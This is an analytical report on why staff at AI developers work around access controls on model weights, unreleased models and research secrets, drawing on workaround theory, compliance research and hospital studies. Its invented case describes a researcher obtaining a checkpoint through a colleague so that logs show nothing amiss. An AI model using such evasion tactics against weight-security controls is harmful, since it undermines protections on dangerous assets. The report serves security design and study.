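# Workarounds to internal access controls at AI developers

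## What AI developers restrict and what counts as a workaround

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit which of their own employees and contractors can reach certain files, models and documents. Most of these limits, such as approvals, security keys and locked-down laptops, are also common in banks and hospitals. Staff in every kind of organisation sometimes get round such limits, usually because the limits stand in the way of their work. Researchers call this a workaround. Workarounds are unusually risky at an AI developer, where a few files can hold the whole product of a training effort that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This report applies decades of research on workarounds, most of it from hospitals, offices and government agencies, to the few companies that hold the most capable AI models, to predict why their staff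 would work around the rules and how the practice would spread from one person to the next.

### Weights, unreleased models and research secrets

A model's weights are the numerical values it acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why weights deserve more protection than anything else a developer owns. They are the product of the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the design of the network before training) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The owner cannot recall a stolen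 copy. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

Few people need direct access to a model's weights. The engineers who train and run the model have to handle the weight files, but RAND noted that most other uses do not require free access to read them in full. A researcher, for example, can query the model through an interface that returns answers without exposing the files.

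An unreleased model is one that the public cannot reach, though the developer's staff may already use it every day. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models in internal use, lists models built for internal chores such as monitoring other models, "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour, and versions tuned to find out how far a dangerous skill could go. Some unreleased models are simply better than anything on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than its invitation-only Mythos 5, and said it had no plans to release the system, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

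Many more people need to use models than need access to their weights. Researchers and engineers use unreleased models in their own work. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with the protections removed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. Data-labelling contractors talk to models and rate the answers, and developers then train on the ratings. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this kind of access to Anthropic's models and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. If these access controls fail, someone can use a capability that the developer meant to withhold. This is easier to stop than a theft of weights because the developer can cut off access once it finds out, but it may find out late. A small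 group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly through a contractor's access, and was still using it when Fortune (2026) reported on it.

Research secrets are the hardest of the three to contain. They include the architecture, training methods, code and results of failed experiments, and they are spread across shared documents, chat channels and people's heads. RAND left the architecture out of its recommendations partly because it is a small piece of information that can leave a company over a network or "in the mind of an engineer", and because many people need it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model faster. Some outsiders need internal documents too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions when it wrote its *Updated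 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a check on one of Anthropic's risk assessments. A leaked secret saves a rival months of work, and it can also help outsiders get access to the other two assets. Earlier leaks about Anthropic's practices helped the group that gained access to Mythos Preview work out where to find it.

### One researcher's day

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on the company's weights. A hypothetical researcher at a company with similar rules would encounter them roughly as follows.

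An access control is a technical or procedural limit on who can reach a system, file or model, and on what terms. For example, a new employee at an AI developer uses a company laptop and proves who she is with a physical security key. The laptop runs only software the company has already approved, so a tool she used in her last job will not start. She cannot use her own laptop to log in to any system that holds model weights.

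An employee's account gives her access to her own team's experiments and little else. This follows the principle of least privilege, which limits each person to the access their current task needs. When her task changes and she needs the model weights for an afternoon, she files a request that a second employee must approve. This rule, called two-party authorization, prevents an intruder who takes over one account, or one employee with bad intentions, from getting the weights alone. It also means she has to wait if her colleague is in a meeting. Once she has access, she must log in again every hour, because a stolen login is less useful if it expires quickly.

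At lunch a friend from another team asks what she is working on, and she changes the subject. Her company practises compartmentalization, which means staff see information only about their own projects. Last month her friend may have solved the problem she is stuck on, but neither of them will find out. In the afternoon she tries to save her results to a storage service the company has not approved, and the transfer fails.

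Every step has a purpose, but each one also takes time or effort or interrupts her work. Security researchers call this friction. By four o'clock she can think of several ways to reduce it tomorrow. She could ask her colleague to approve requests without reading them, or keep her access open after the job is done in case she needs it again.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict such controls are at a real company. Anthropic's second risk report, in August 2026, listed the same ten controls, but the company redacted caveats on six of them without indicating which, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report.

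### Defining a workaround

Scholars of information systems have used the word "workaround" loosely. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, reviewed 84 papers that defined the term or gave an example of it. They found five families of definitions, some broad enough to include sabotage and honest mistakes. From the behaviour the papers described, they derived a narrower definition. Under this definition, an organisation designs a path to some goal, in its rules or its software, but something prevents the user from finishing the work satisfactorily that way. The user then deliberately takes another path to the same goal without removing the block.

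For security, it matters that the block people work around can be a deliberate safeguard. Hospitals slow down the handling of medicines on purpose to prevent errors, and one study in the review found that nurses short of time came to see even the duty to confirm a high-risk drug with a second nurse as an obstacle. Two-party authorization for model weights is designed the same way and also requires a busy colleague to confirm. It also matters that a workaround can involve the official system. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk identified three forms of workaround: using the system in a way its designers did not intend (sharing a password, for instance), bypassing it (writing on paper instead of in the electronic record), and using it correctly while keeping a second, unofficial system alongside.

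The older *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) defines a workaround more broadly, as any goal-driven adaptation of an existing way of working that aims to overcome or bypass an obstacle. It sets four conditions: an established process or policy, a person with a goal, a perceived obstacle to that goal, and the person's ability to devise and carry out a way around it. The goal may be purely personal, and the workaround may be ethical, questionable or fraudulent.

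The two accounts differ on cases like one from an American hospital, where employees lost their jobs for looking up the medical records of a congresswoman who had been shot. The study that reported the case called it an illegitimate workaround, and it fits Alter's definition. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk reject it because the hospital had designed no path to the employees' goal, which was to satisfy their curiosity about a patient. On this narrower reading, a workaround is a deliberate departure from a prescribed procedure or control in order to get work done. The narrower reading is more useful for AI developers because it separates the researcher who skips a required step to finish an experiment from the contractor who plays with a restricted model for fun. A company could give the researcher a faster approved route, but no improvement to the route would satisfy the contractor.

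### Conduct that resembles a workaround

A workaround is intentional, unlike a mistake. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, to the public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* records this as an error. By that account it was not a workaround, because nobody had chosen a shortcut.

A misconfigured control is a fault in the safeguard, and the people it governs may not know about it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons, did not run on the company's human feedback platforms for eleven months because a flag meant for internal use had switched them off. The contractors who used those platforms broke no rule. If some of them had discovered the gap and started relying on it to work faster, that would have been a workaround, even though the system would have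 been in the same technical state.

An authorized exception is a departure that the organisation permits and records. Anthropic exempts some users from those classifiers after vetting them by hand, so that they can do legitimate work the filters would otherwise block. The reviews are less strict about this distinction than a security team would be. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk still call it a workaround when management approves a detour around bad software, because the software stays bad. For access to weights, permission and a record distinguish an exception from a workaround, because they let someone check afterwards who did what and withdraw the exception when it is no longer needed. Alter describes a hotel marketing manager who found the company's internet restrictions unworkable and paid for a private connection from home himself, with the tacit support of his boss and the hotel's general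 manager. That was still a workaround, because a manager's silence provides neither permission nor a record.

A thief wants the asset itself, while an employee who works around a rule wants to finish a task. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, reports that at least two of them have had research-related intellectual property stolen. Theft and workarounds can involve the same act. A researcher who copies a confidential file to a personal laptop to work on it over the weekend leaves much the same trace as one who copies it for a competitor, so an investigator reading the logs would need other evidence to determine the purpose.

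Whistleblowing is not a workaround, because its goal is to report suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, rather than to get the day's work done. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its safety policy to the officer responsible for that policy, a commitment that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and scores highly. An employee who uses that channel breaks no rule, though one who goes to a regulator or a newspaper may knowingly break a confidentiality rule.

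### The limits of the evidence

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure how often staff at an AI developer work around access controls, or to ask them why. Several works cover related subjects. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, but its subject was how attackers might steal model weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades companies' written commitments. It gave Anthropic 90% for a culture in which staff can speak up and 50% for its wider risk culture, the latter based on a passage about security training. Neither score measures what employees do day to day. Anthropic has also surveyed staff about their use of models, but that survey, which METR mentions among its non-public evidence, concerned how much AI speeds up research.

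Some of the missing information may exist in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that interviews with staff could reveal "a culture of corner-cutting", though this isn't evidence that they would. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies send most of their evidence on insider threats to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. This is sensible, but it will keep that evidence from the public. The incidents that companies make public are a skewed sample, since companies can report only what they notice, and a workaround that succeeds without causing visible problems is likely to go unnoticed.

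So the case rests largely on inference from other workplaces. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found that, apart from reviews, almost all the papers that theorised about workarounds relied on interviews and observation, and that only one tested its model statistically. Such work can show why people use workarounds, but it is poor at showing how many do. The reasons should apply reasonably well to AI developers, because waiting for a second person's approval is much the same in a research lab as in a hospital ward. The rates may differ, because Alter's fourth condition is the ability to devise a way round the obstacle, and AI developers employ people who write software for a living.

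## How a blocked task becomes a workaround

Alter's four conditions make a workaround possible. His article also describes how one comes about, in seven steps that he drew from more than 300 articles on workarounds in hospitals, call centres, factories and public offices. An invented case illustrates the steps. On a Thursday afternoon, a researcher at an AI developer is finishing a comparison of two training methods, which she has to present at nine the next morning. She needs one more checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training, but it belongs to a project she left two months ago, and she lost access to it when she moved.

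### Seven steps to a workaround

The first two steps happen before anyone meets an obstacle. Step one covers the intentions, goals and interests of everyone involved. The company's managers want fast research and secure weights, the engineers who built the access system had instructions only about the weights, and the researcher wants her talk to go well. Alter points out that managers and designers may misunderstand each other, so that the finished system suits neither. Step two is the resulting structure of rules, performance targets, monitoring and rewards. Here the rule is that the checkpoint's owner must approve the researcher's request. The company promotes people for finished research and has never promoted anyone for approving requests quickly.

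In the third step, a person perceives a need for a workaround. The checkpoint's owner is on a plane until noon on Friday, so the researcher will miss her deadline if she uses the official route. A mistaken perception has the same effect as a real obstacle. Alter cites office staff who did not know where to enter credit card payments in their new software and typed them into a field meant for something else. The researcher's company may well have a duty officer who can approve urgent requests, but if she doesn't know that, she will still think she needs a workaround.

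The fourth step is to think of possible ways around the block, each with a rough idea of its drawbacks, benefits and risks. She could give the talk without the last comparison, use an older checkpoint she can still reach, or ask a former teammate for a copy. Only the copy would break a rule. She thinks of it because she knows who still has access. A new employee would not know this, and Alter treats such knowledge as essential. She also considers the monitoring, and assumes the logs will show her teammate opening a file the teammate opens every day.

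In the fifth step, she chooses what to do. Alter bases this step partly on the psychologist Icek Ajzen's 1991 theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them, and whether they believe they can carry it out. All three point towards getting the copy, because she helped to train this model and finds it absurd that she cannot open it, her old team does such favours all the time, and she only has to send one message. The sixth step, carrying out the workaround, can take minutes or, if someone has to write software, months. Her teammate has the copy ready by five o'clock.

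The last step is the consequences, which Alter divides into local and broader ones. Locally, the comparison is complete and the talk goes well. More broadly, a copy of the weights now sits outside the restricted project, and there is no record of why. If the weights leak, the logs will point an investigator to the teammate. Her managers also learn nothing about the approval rule, because the talk was on time and they never saw the delay. One of Alter's examples is a telephone switching station that served New York's airports, where staff had disabled battery alarms that kept going off for no reason. This was one of several causes that let a manageable power cut ground flights for 85,000 passengers.

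A workaround can also outlast the problem that prompted it. In Alter's scheme, an improvisation takes seconds or minutes and becomes routine over days or weeks. Over months or years it can lead the organisation to change its official process, but does not always. In one factory he describes, engineers installed a temporary manual fix for a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on the fix and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never got the full benefit of the machine. The researcher still has her copy of the checkpoint, and she will need another one next month.

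Alter acknowledges that little evidence tests this theory. He adjusted it until it fitted the examples he had found, many of the original accounts lacked the detail he needed to check every step, and he found no account of a workaround that someone considered but never tried. The theory therefore identifies what the researcher is likely to weigh, but it cannot explain why a colleague in the same position would wait until Friday. *Understanding theory of workarounds in practice* (2019) sorted 20 later papers by the seven steps, which showed how other researchers' explanations fit the scheme but did not test whether people go through the steps in that order.

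### The compliance budget

Alter treats the decision as a single event. But the researcher meets many security rules in a day, and the earlier ones may affect how she responds to this one. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The reasons they gave concerned what they would personally gain or lose by complying, and what they thought the organisation would gain or lose. Beautement and colleagues proposed that every employee has a limited willingness to put up with security, and that each rule uses up some of it. They argued that managers should treat this compliance budget like a financial one, because it can limit how well any security measure works.

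*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the idea, lists what employees weigh: physical and mental effort, delay, having to restart a task, the risk of sanctions, and the financial loss or damaged reputation the organisation might suffer. The slides add that the burden an employee perceives matters more than the burden a security team could measure, and that the burden accumulates over tasks.

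Suppose that before Thursday afternoon the researcher had already waited a day for permission to install a program, lost an hour's work when her login expired, and filled in two forms to share a document with another team. The checkpoint request takes five minutes to file. A security team that reviewed each control separately would find them all reasonable and would be puzzled that she balked at the checkpoint request. If the budget works as described, people use it up on rules in the order they encounter them, regardless of what each rule protects. A company could exhaust its staff's patience with software approvals before they reach the controls on model weights.

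Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a budget exists but cannot establish it or measure its size. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) had a larger sample of 126 employees, and a conflict between security and productive work stood out among their reasons for not complying. This supports the view that employees weigh the burden of complying. It is weaker evidence for a budget, because someone who had met no other rule all week would make the same complaint about a single rule that blocked an urgent task. To test for a budget, researchers would have to increase the burden of unrelated rules and see whether people then broke the rule in question more often, which interviews cannot do.

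People who run out of patience do not always break a rule. The slides also list employees who stop answering email from home, refuse a company laptop, avoid working with outsiders or leave. In the invented case, the researcher might drop the last comparison, and the company would lose a result without a violation appearing in any log.

### When refusing advice is rational

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who stop complying are often not making a mistake, a question the budget idea leaves open. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was writing about the advice ordinary internet users receive on passwords, fraudulent websites and browser warnings. Such advice helps only the few who would otherwise fall victim, but everyone who follows it spends effort on it every day. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which the advice lowers the share of users harmed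 by an attack in a year, and *H* the harm to each victim. For the advice to do more good than harm, the effort each user spends on it in a year must be worth less than Δ*p* × *H*.

Herley mostly counted the harm in time, because banks refund most of the money. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours sorting it out, the average user loses six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more of people's time than the attack does. For phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to collect passwords, he used a rate of 0.37% of users a year, which at 10 hours a victim makes the average loss 2.22 minutes a year. If following advice to inspect web addresses took a minute a day, that would add up to 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. Across 180 million American adults online, with their time valued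 at twice the minimum wage, the advice would cost $15.9 billion a year and the clean-up $96 million.

Herley assumed a minute a day, but his conclusion holds even at one second a day. That adds up to six minutes a year, nearly three times the loss from phishing. His inputs date from 2009. He thought much of the advice would be beneficial if following it took no effort, and he added a note saying that the paper was not an encouragement to ignore security policies.

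One of Herley's examples is close to the researcher's experience. Browsers warn users when a website's security certificate, which vouches for the site's identity, is faulty. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm, so for practical purposes every warning was a false alarm. An approval rule can look similar to the researcher if she has waited for approval forty times, had every request granted, and never seen the rule stop a thief.

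The argument changes when it moves from consumers to employees, because the researcher spends the time while the company, and perhaps the public, would suffer from stolen weights. Herley's condition can instead be worked out for the company, with invented figures for the effort. If an approval rule takes 500 employees half an hour each per week for 48 weeks, that is 12,000 hours, or $2.4 million a year at $200 an hour. If a theft cost the company only $78 million, which is what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, the rule would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of theft by about three percentage points. At a loss of $1 billion, a cut of about a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

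So a rule can be worthwhile for the company but not for the individual employees who follow it. Herley's trust in users' judgement also applies less here. He thought users understood their risks better than security experts did, because users responded to average harm while experts talked about the worst case. That makes sense for a nuisance that hits one user in 270 each year. But most employees will never witness the theft of a model's weights, so they get no such feedback about it, and a single theft would be very damaging.

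### A break-even calculation

A company can try to deter workarounds by punishing employees who break the rule. The penalty has to be larger the longer the official route takes and the less likely an employee thinks she is to be caught. If the official route takes her *C* hours, she thinks her chance of being caught is *d*, and she would work *P* hours to avoid the penalty, then the penalty deters her when *d* × *P* is greater than *C*. The break-even penalty is therefore *C* ÷ *d*.

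If approval takes 6 hours and a researcher thinks she has a 1% chance of being caught each time she uses a workaround, the penalty must feel like 600 hours of work, or fifteen 40-hour weeks, to deter her. She would expect to use the workaround about a hundred times before anyone caught her, saving 600 hours. If approval takes 30 minutes, a penalty that feels like 50 hours of work is enough.

| Time the official route costs | Break-even penalty at 1% chance of detection | At 5% | At 20% |
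|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 600 hours | 120 hours | 30 hours |
| 30 minutes | 50 hours | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |

Cutting the delay from 6 hours to 30 minutes lowers the penalty needed to deter a workaround as much as raising the chance of detection from 1% to 12%. If the worst the company can do is dismiss an employee, and she would work 1,000 hours to avoid that, then at a 1% chance of detection no threat will stop her from using a workaround to avoid a delay of more than 10 hours.

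If she needs 15 minutes to find her teammate and explain, the workaround saves her only the approval delay minus those 15 minutes. The break-even penalty then falls slightly for the 6-hour delay, from 600 hours to 575, but halves for the 30-minute delay, from 50 hours to 25. If approval takes only 15 minutes, she gains nothing by breaking the rule, and the company needs no penalty.

The formula assumes a researcher who cares only about her own time. Most people also dislike breaking rules or worry about the harm they might do, and either feeling lowers the penalty a company needs to deter them. Survey results are mixed on how much sanctions deter employees. The value of *d* is the researcher's own estimate, so monitoring that staff do not know about catches people without deterring them. That estimate is probably close to zero in many workplaces. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) asked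 hospital staff about security rules for *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* and found that workarounds went unpunished and, in most settings, unnoticed.

### The evidence from hospitals

Researchers have studied workarounds more closely in hospitals than anywhere else, largely for practical reasons. Nurses' workarounds often happen at the bedside, where researchers can watch them and compare what they saw with the equipment's logs. There are many hospitals, and many of them buy the same few systems. Medication errors hurt patients, so public money is available to study them. AI developers are harder to study because there are few of them, their staff work on screens, and the companies would have to let outsiders watch work they are trying to keep secret.

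The fullest study is *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), which covered five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. Before giving a drug, nurses had to scan the package and the patient's wristband, and the computer raised an alert if the two did not match. The researchers made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29 nurses and several managers, attended staff meetings, and took part in one hospital's exercise to map what could go wrong. They also analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals.

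The study identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses carried drugs for several patients at once, scanned one package twice, or kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, carts and their own belts. When a high-risk drug needed a second nurse's confirmation, the second nurse sometimes confirmed without looking. Two-party authorization at an AI developer could fail the same way. Many of the causes were ordinary problems such as flat batteries, lost wireless connections, torn labels, chewed wristbands, and carts too big for the room. These problems gave nurses many reasons to perceive a need for a workaround, which is Alter's third step.

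The logs covered 307,698 doses of medicine, and nurses had overridden the system for 10.3% of them. This figure includes nurses who met a smudged label, used the hospital's override and recorded their reason, which is close to an authorized exception. It misses nurses who scanned a spare barcode from a door frame, because the computer recorded a perfect match, so it does not measure workarounds. A log would also miss the researcher's borrowed checkpoint, because it would show a person with permission opening a file. The hospital study listed the errors that each workaround could cause but did not count the errors that followed, so it does not show how many patients were harmed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a study by Mulac and colleagues that found barcode problems still rampant 13 years later.

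The 2015 study of computer access covers controls more like those at an AI developer, but its evidence is looser. Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, questioned 19 security and IT specialists, and collected reports from medical discussion lists. They describe workarounds as the norm and often taught as correct practice, but they give no counts. They saw whole hospital units share one password. They also cite an earlier observer, Heckle, who saw clinicians offer their logged-in session to the next person as a courtesy. One clinician used a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes, and needed a minute to get back in. The clinician estimated that logging in took almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day. At the same speed, a researcher who has to log in again every hour would lose only about ten minutes in a ten-hour day. The burden at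 an AI developer therefore probably lies more in waiting for approvals than in passwords.

Koppel, Smith and colleagues also found the same problem as the researcher's among doctors in training. The hospital designed permissions around a fixed job, but these doctors move to a different service every 30 days, and their permissions have to move with them. A colleague may then ask a trainee about a former patient whose record the trainee can no longer open.

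Among these studies, only *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, 2017), from Israel, counted how many people had taken part in such sharing. The researchers ran a four-question online survey for a year, recruiting through their own colleagues and medical groups on Facebook. They asked respondents whether they had ever received someone else's login, because people might hesitate to admit giving away their own. Of the 299 who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes, including all 45 residents (doctors in specialist training). The 171 who gave a number reported receiving an average of 4.75 logins each.

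Only 12% of the roughly 2,500 people who saw the survey answered it, and those who remembered borrowing a login may have been the most interested in doing so. If none of the others had ever borrowed one, the rate among everyone who saw the survey would be about 9%. The question also covered a whole career, so a senior doctor who used a borrowed login once as a student counts as a yes. The survey shows that the practice is common among those who replied, but it does not give a rate for hospitals in general, let alone for AI developers.

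The reasons respondents chose differed by job. Among interns, 83% said they had no account although their work required one, against 33% of everyone else, and 69% said their permissions were too narrow for their duties, against 24%. Among nurses, only 10% chose the first reason and 15% the second, and only 57.5% had ever received a login. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that hospitals can match nurses' permissions to their job because rules limit nurses to a defined list of tasks. A doctor may have to do almost anything, and juniors take on whatever seniors delegate on a busy night.

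If that explanation is right, AI researchers resemble interns more than nurses. They change projects and cannot say in advance which files an experiment will need, so least privilege will often leave them short of access. But colleagues will find it hard to condemn a doctor who borrows a login to treat a patient, whereas a researcher's only justification would be a talk. This might make workarounds rarer at AI developers, unless colleagues there treat deadlines as seriously as hospital staff treat emergencies.

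### Habit, inattention and rules not understood

A cost-benefit account explains much of this evidence, perhaps too easily. Nobody can observe perceived costs directly, and if a theorist infers them from what people do, every choice looks rational, whatever its cause. Herley's argument has this weakness. He showed that following the advice costs more than it saves and that most people ignore it, and he concluded that they had judged it not worth following. The data would have been the same if they had never thought about it.

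Habit is one such cause. The first time the researcher asked for a copy, she weighed her options. By the fifth time, she asks her teammate for checkpoints out of habit and no longer considers the alternatives. Alter acknowledges that his sequence reflects a basically rationalist view, and it fits the first occasion much better than the fifth. A heavier penalty may not deter her because she has stopped weighing the consequences. A faster approval process might fail for the same reason if she never looks at it again.

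Inattention is different because the person doesn't choose to break the rule. In the barcode study, scanners could beep for both good and bad scans, and nurses confused the sounds or ignored them. Some nurses also stopped checking the drug and the patient by eye because they trusted the scanner to catch mistakes. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues call this a false sense of security. The same could happen with two-party authorization, where each person may rely on the other to check the request.

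Others do not know the rule or its purpose. The same study lists nurses who had not been trained properly, who did not know that scanning added any safety beyond their own checks, or who did not know the hospital's policies. Alter adds that workarounds are more likely to cause new problems when their creators do not understand why the original procedure exists. An employee who does not know that checkpoints are as sensitive as finished models may treat one like any other large file.

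The narrow definition of a workaround excludes people who do not know the rule. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues counted such cases anyway, and a security team reading a log could not tell them from deliberate ones. No penalty can deter these people, because someone unaware of a rule sees no chance of punishment, which makes *d* in the break-even formula zero. In the hospitals, the researchers linked this ignorance to high staff turnover, agency nurses and transfers between units. At an AI developer, contractors, new employees and people who have just changed teams would be the most likely not to know a rule.

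## What predicts whether employees follow security rules

Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to study why two people who meet the same obstacle behave differently. Logs record what an employee did, and an observer can see what prompted it, such as a torn label on a hospital ward, but neither method explains the difference. In the questionnaires, researchers ask employees what they think of a rule, what their colleagues expect, how likely they are to get caught and whether they follow the rule. They then look for the beliefs associated with following it.

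Many of these surveys describe a fictional employee and ask respondents to estimate the chance that they would do the same. Moody, Siponen and Pahnila (2018), in *Toward a Unified Model of Information Security Policy Compliance*, reprint a typical scenario, which D'Arcy and colleagues used in 2014. Jim is off sick when a coworker of equal rank phones, needing a file on Jim's computer. Jim shares his password, though he knows company policy forbids it. He is in much the same position as the teammate who copied the checkpoint for the researcher.

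### The main explanations

Fear of punishment was one of the first explanations for compliance that security researchers tested. They took it from criminology, where it is called deterrence theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) divides the theory into how severe, how certain and how swift employees think a sanction would be. A sanction can be formal, such as an official reprimand, or informal, such as losing the respect of colleagues. The break-even formula for the researcher's borrowed checkpoint is a simplified version of this theory that multiplies severity by certainty.

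According to protection motivation theory, from psychology, an employee who receives a warning judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. She also judges whether the recommended precaution works, whether she can carry it out and how much of a burden it will be. Moody and colleagues describe a related theory in which people who feel threatened, and have no response they trust, deal with the fear instead of the danger by avoiding the warnings or deciding not to believe them. On this account, a training session about foreign spies could backfire if the only protection it offers staff is a slow approval form.

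Other theories give more weight to attitudes and norms. An attitude is how favourably someone views an act. Normative beliefs are what she thinks the people who matter to her expect of her, and personal norms are her own sense of right and wrong. One such theory is Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which Alter built into his account of workarounds.

The criminologists Sykes and Matza proposed neutralization theory in 1957 to explain how people who accept a rule can still justify exceptions to themselves. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, applied the theory to information security and tested it alongside sanctions. They asked employees whether it was OK to violate the security policy if, for instance, "no harm is done", the company had not advertised the policy, or the employee did not understand it.

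The researcher with the borrowed checkpoint could use any of the six justifications that Moody and colleagues list. She could say that nobody got hurt (denial of injury), that she wasn't to blame because the approver was on a plane (denial of responsibility), that she had to finish the talk (defence of necessity), or that she owed it to her team (appeal to higher loyalties). She could also say that the security staff cut corners themselves (condemnation of the condemners), or that obeying every other rule makes up for this lapse (the metaphor of the ledger). The University of New Hampshire's *How a company's ethical climate impacts individuals' noncompliance* gives similar examples from Gwebu and Wang's work, such as employees who share passwords and believe they have saved the firm time or money.

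Neutralization theory has trouble separating excuses from good reasons, because both can use the same words. The approver really was on a plane. In neutralization theory, this is something the researcher tells herself, whereas Alter would treat it as the obstacle that started the process. A single questionnaire also can't show whether she thought of the justification before or after she asked for the copy, and if she thought of it afterwards, it didn't cause her to ask.

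The remaining proposed predictors are stress and resentment. *Revealing the Cyber Security Non-Compliance "Attribution Gulf"* (Ophoff and Renaud, 2021) collects the causes that researchers have proposed for non-compliance, including anxiety, fear and stress produced by security itself. Resentment appears in the literature as reactance, in which people who feel controlled by someone else try to reassert themselves. Control balance theory, another theory from criminology, similarly predicts that people who are under more control than they exert will break rules to correct the imbalance. Moody and colleagues say they were the first to apply it to information security.

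### Attitudes, norms and the weak link with punishment

Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2017), in *Seeing the forest and the trees*, combined the results of 25 studies. They sorted 105 of the studies' variables into 17 categories, corrected for unreliable questionnaires, gave larger samples more weight and calculated an average for each category. An effect size of this kind reads roughly like a correlation, where 0 means no link with compliance and 1 a perfect one. A negative figure means that compliance falls as the factor rises. These are some of the 17:

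| What employees reported | Link with compliance |
|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to complying | 0.57 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 |
| Belief that others expect them to comply | 0.54 |
| Commitment of top management | 0.47 |
| Chance of detection | 0.41 |
| Confidence that they can comply | 0.38 |
| Severity of the threat | 0.34 |
| Expectation of punishment | 0.33 |
| Cost of complying | −0.33 |
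| Severity of punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards | 0.05 |

If these figures are squared like correlations, attitude accounts for about a third of the differences in compliance between employees, and severity of punishment for about 1%. Cram and colleagues concluded that the strongest factors are personal and hard for managers to influence, while the rewards and punishments that managers control are near the bottom. This seems too pessimistic, because managers can also show their own commitment to security and make complying less burdensome, and both are moderately linked to compliance.

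In these figures, detection had a much stronger link with compliance than severity did, whereas the break-even formula assumes that doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. But another review, *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security*, rates the certainty and the severity of sanctions as equally weak, with effects of at least 0.1, and finds effects of at least 0.3 only for attitude and perceived usefulness. So the evidence that sanctions have a weak link with compliance is better than the evidence that detection matters more than severity.

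The ranking changes for specific rules. Cram and colleagues separated studies of security policy in general from studies of one requirement, such as scanning for viruses. The link between compliance and what others expect was 0.63 for general policy but only 0.20 for specific rules, and the link with severity of punishment fell from 0.29 to 0.04. The link with the burden of complying stayed about as strong, at −0.32 for general policy and −0.37 for specific rules. Controls on model weights are specific rules, so the figures for specific rules are more relevant to an AI developer. In those figures, the burden of a rule matters more than colleagues' expectations or the size of the penalty. There were too few studies to make the same comparison for attitude.

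In 14 of the 17 categories behind these averages, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. *Variables influencing information security policy compliance*, an earlier review of 29 studies and more than 60 variables, found "no clear winners" among the variables or the theories. Cram and colleagues later extended their own analysis to 95 papers and judged that poorly chosen theory had hampered much of the field.

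### When sanctions matter

Trang and Brendel pooled 35 studies published between 2003 and 2018, with 10,547 observations, to find when sanctions work. The severity, certainty and speed of sanctions were each positively linked to compliance, and formal and informal sanctions did about equally well. The links were stronger for malicious conduct and in countries where people more readily accept unequal power or are less comfortable with uncertainty.

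The result for malicious conduct makes sense, since deterrence theory began as a theory of crime. Someone planning to sell a file has a reason to think about getting caught, while Jim, on the phone with a colleague, may not think about it at all. But the finding rests on little evidence. Only one study in the pool concerned plainly malicious conduct, so Trang and Brendel merged it with a "partially malicious" group that included unauthorized access, which could arguably cover a borrowed checkpoint.

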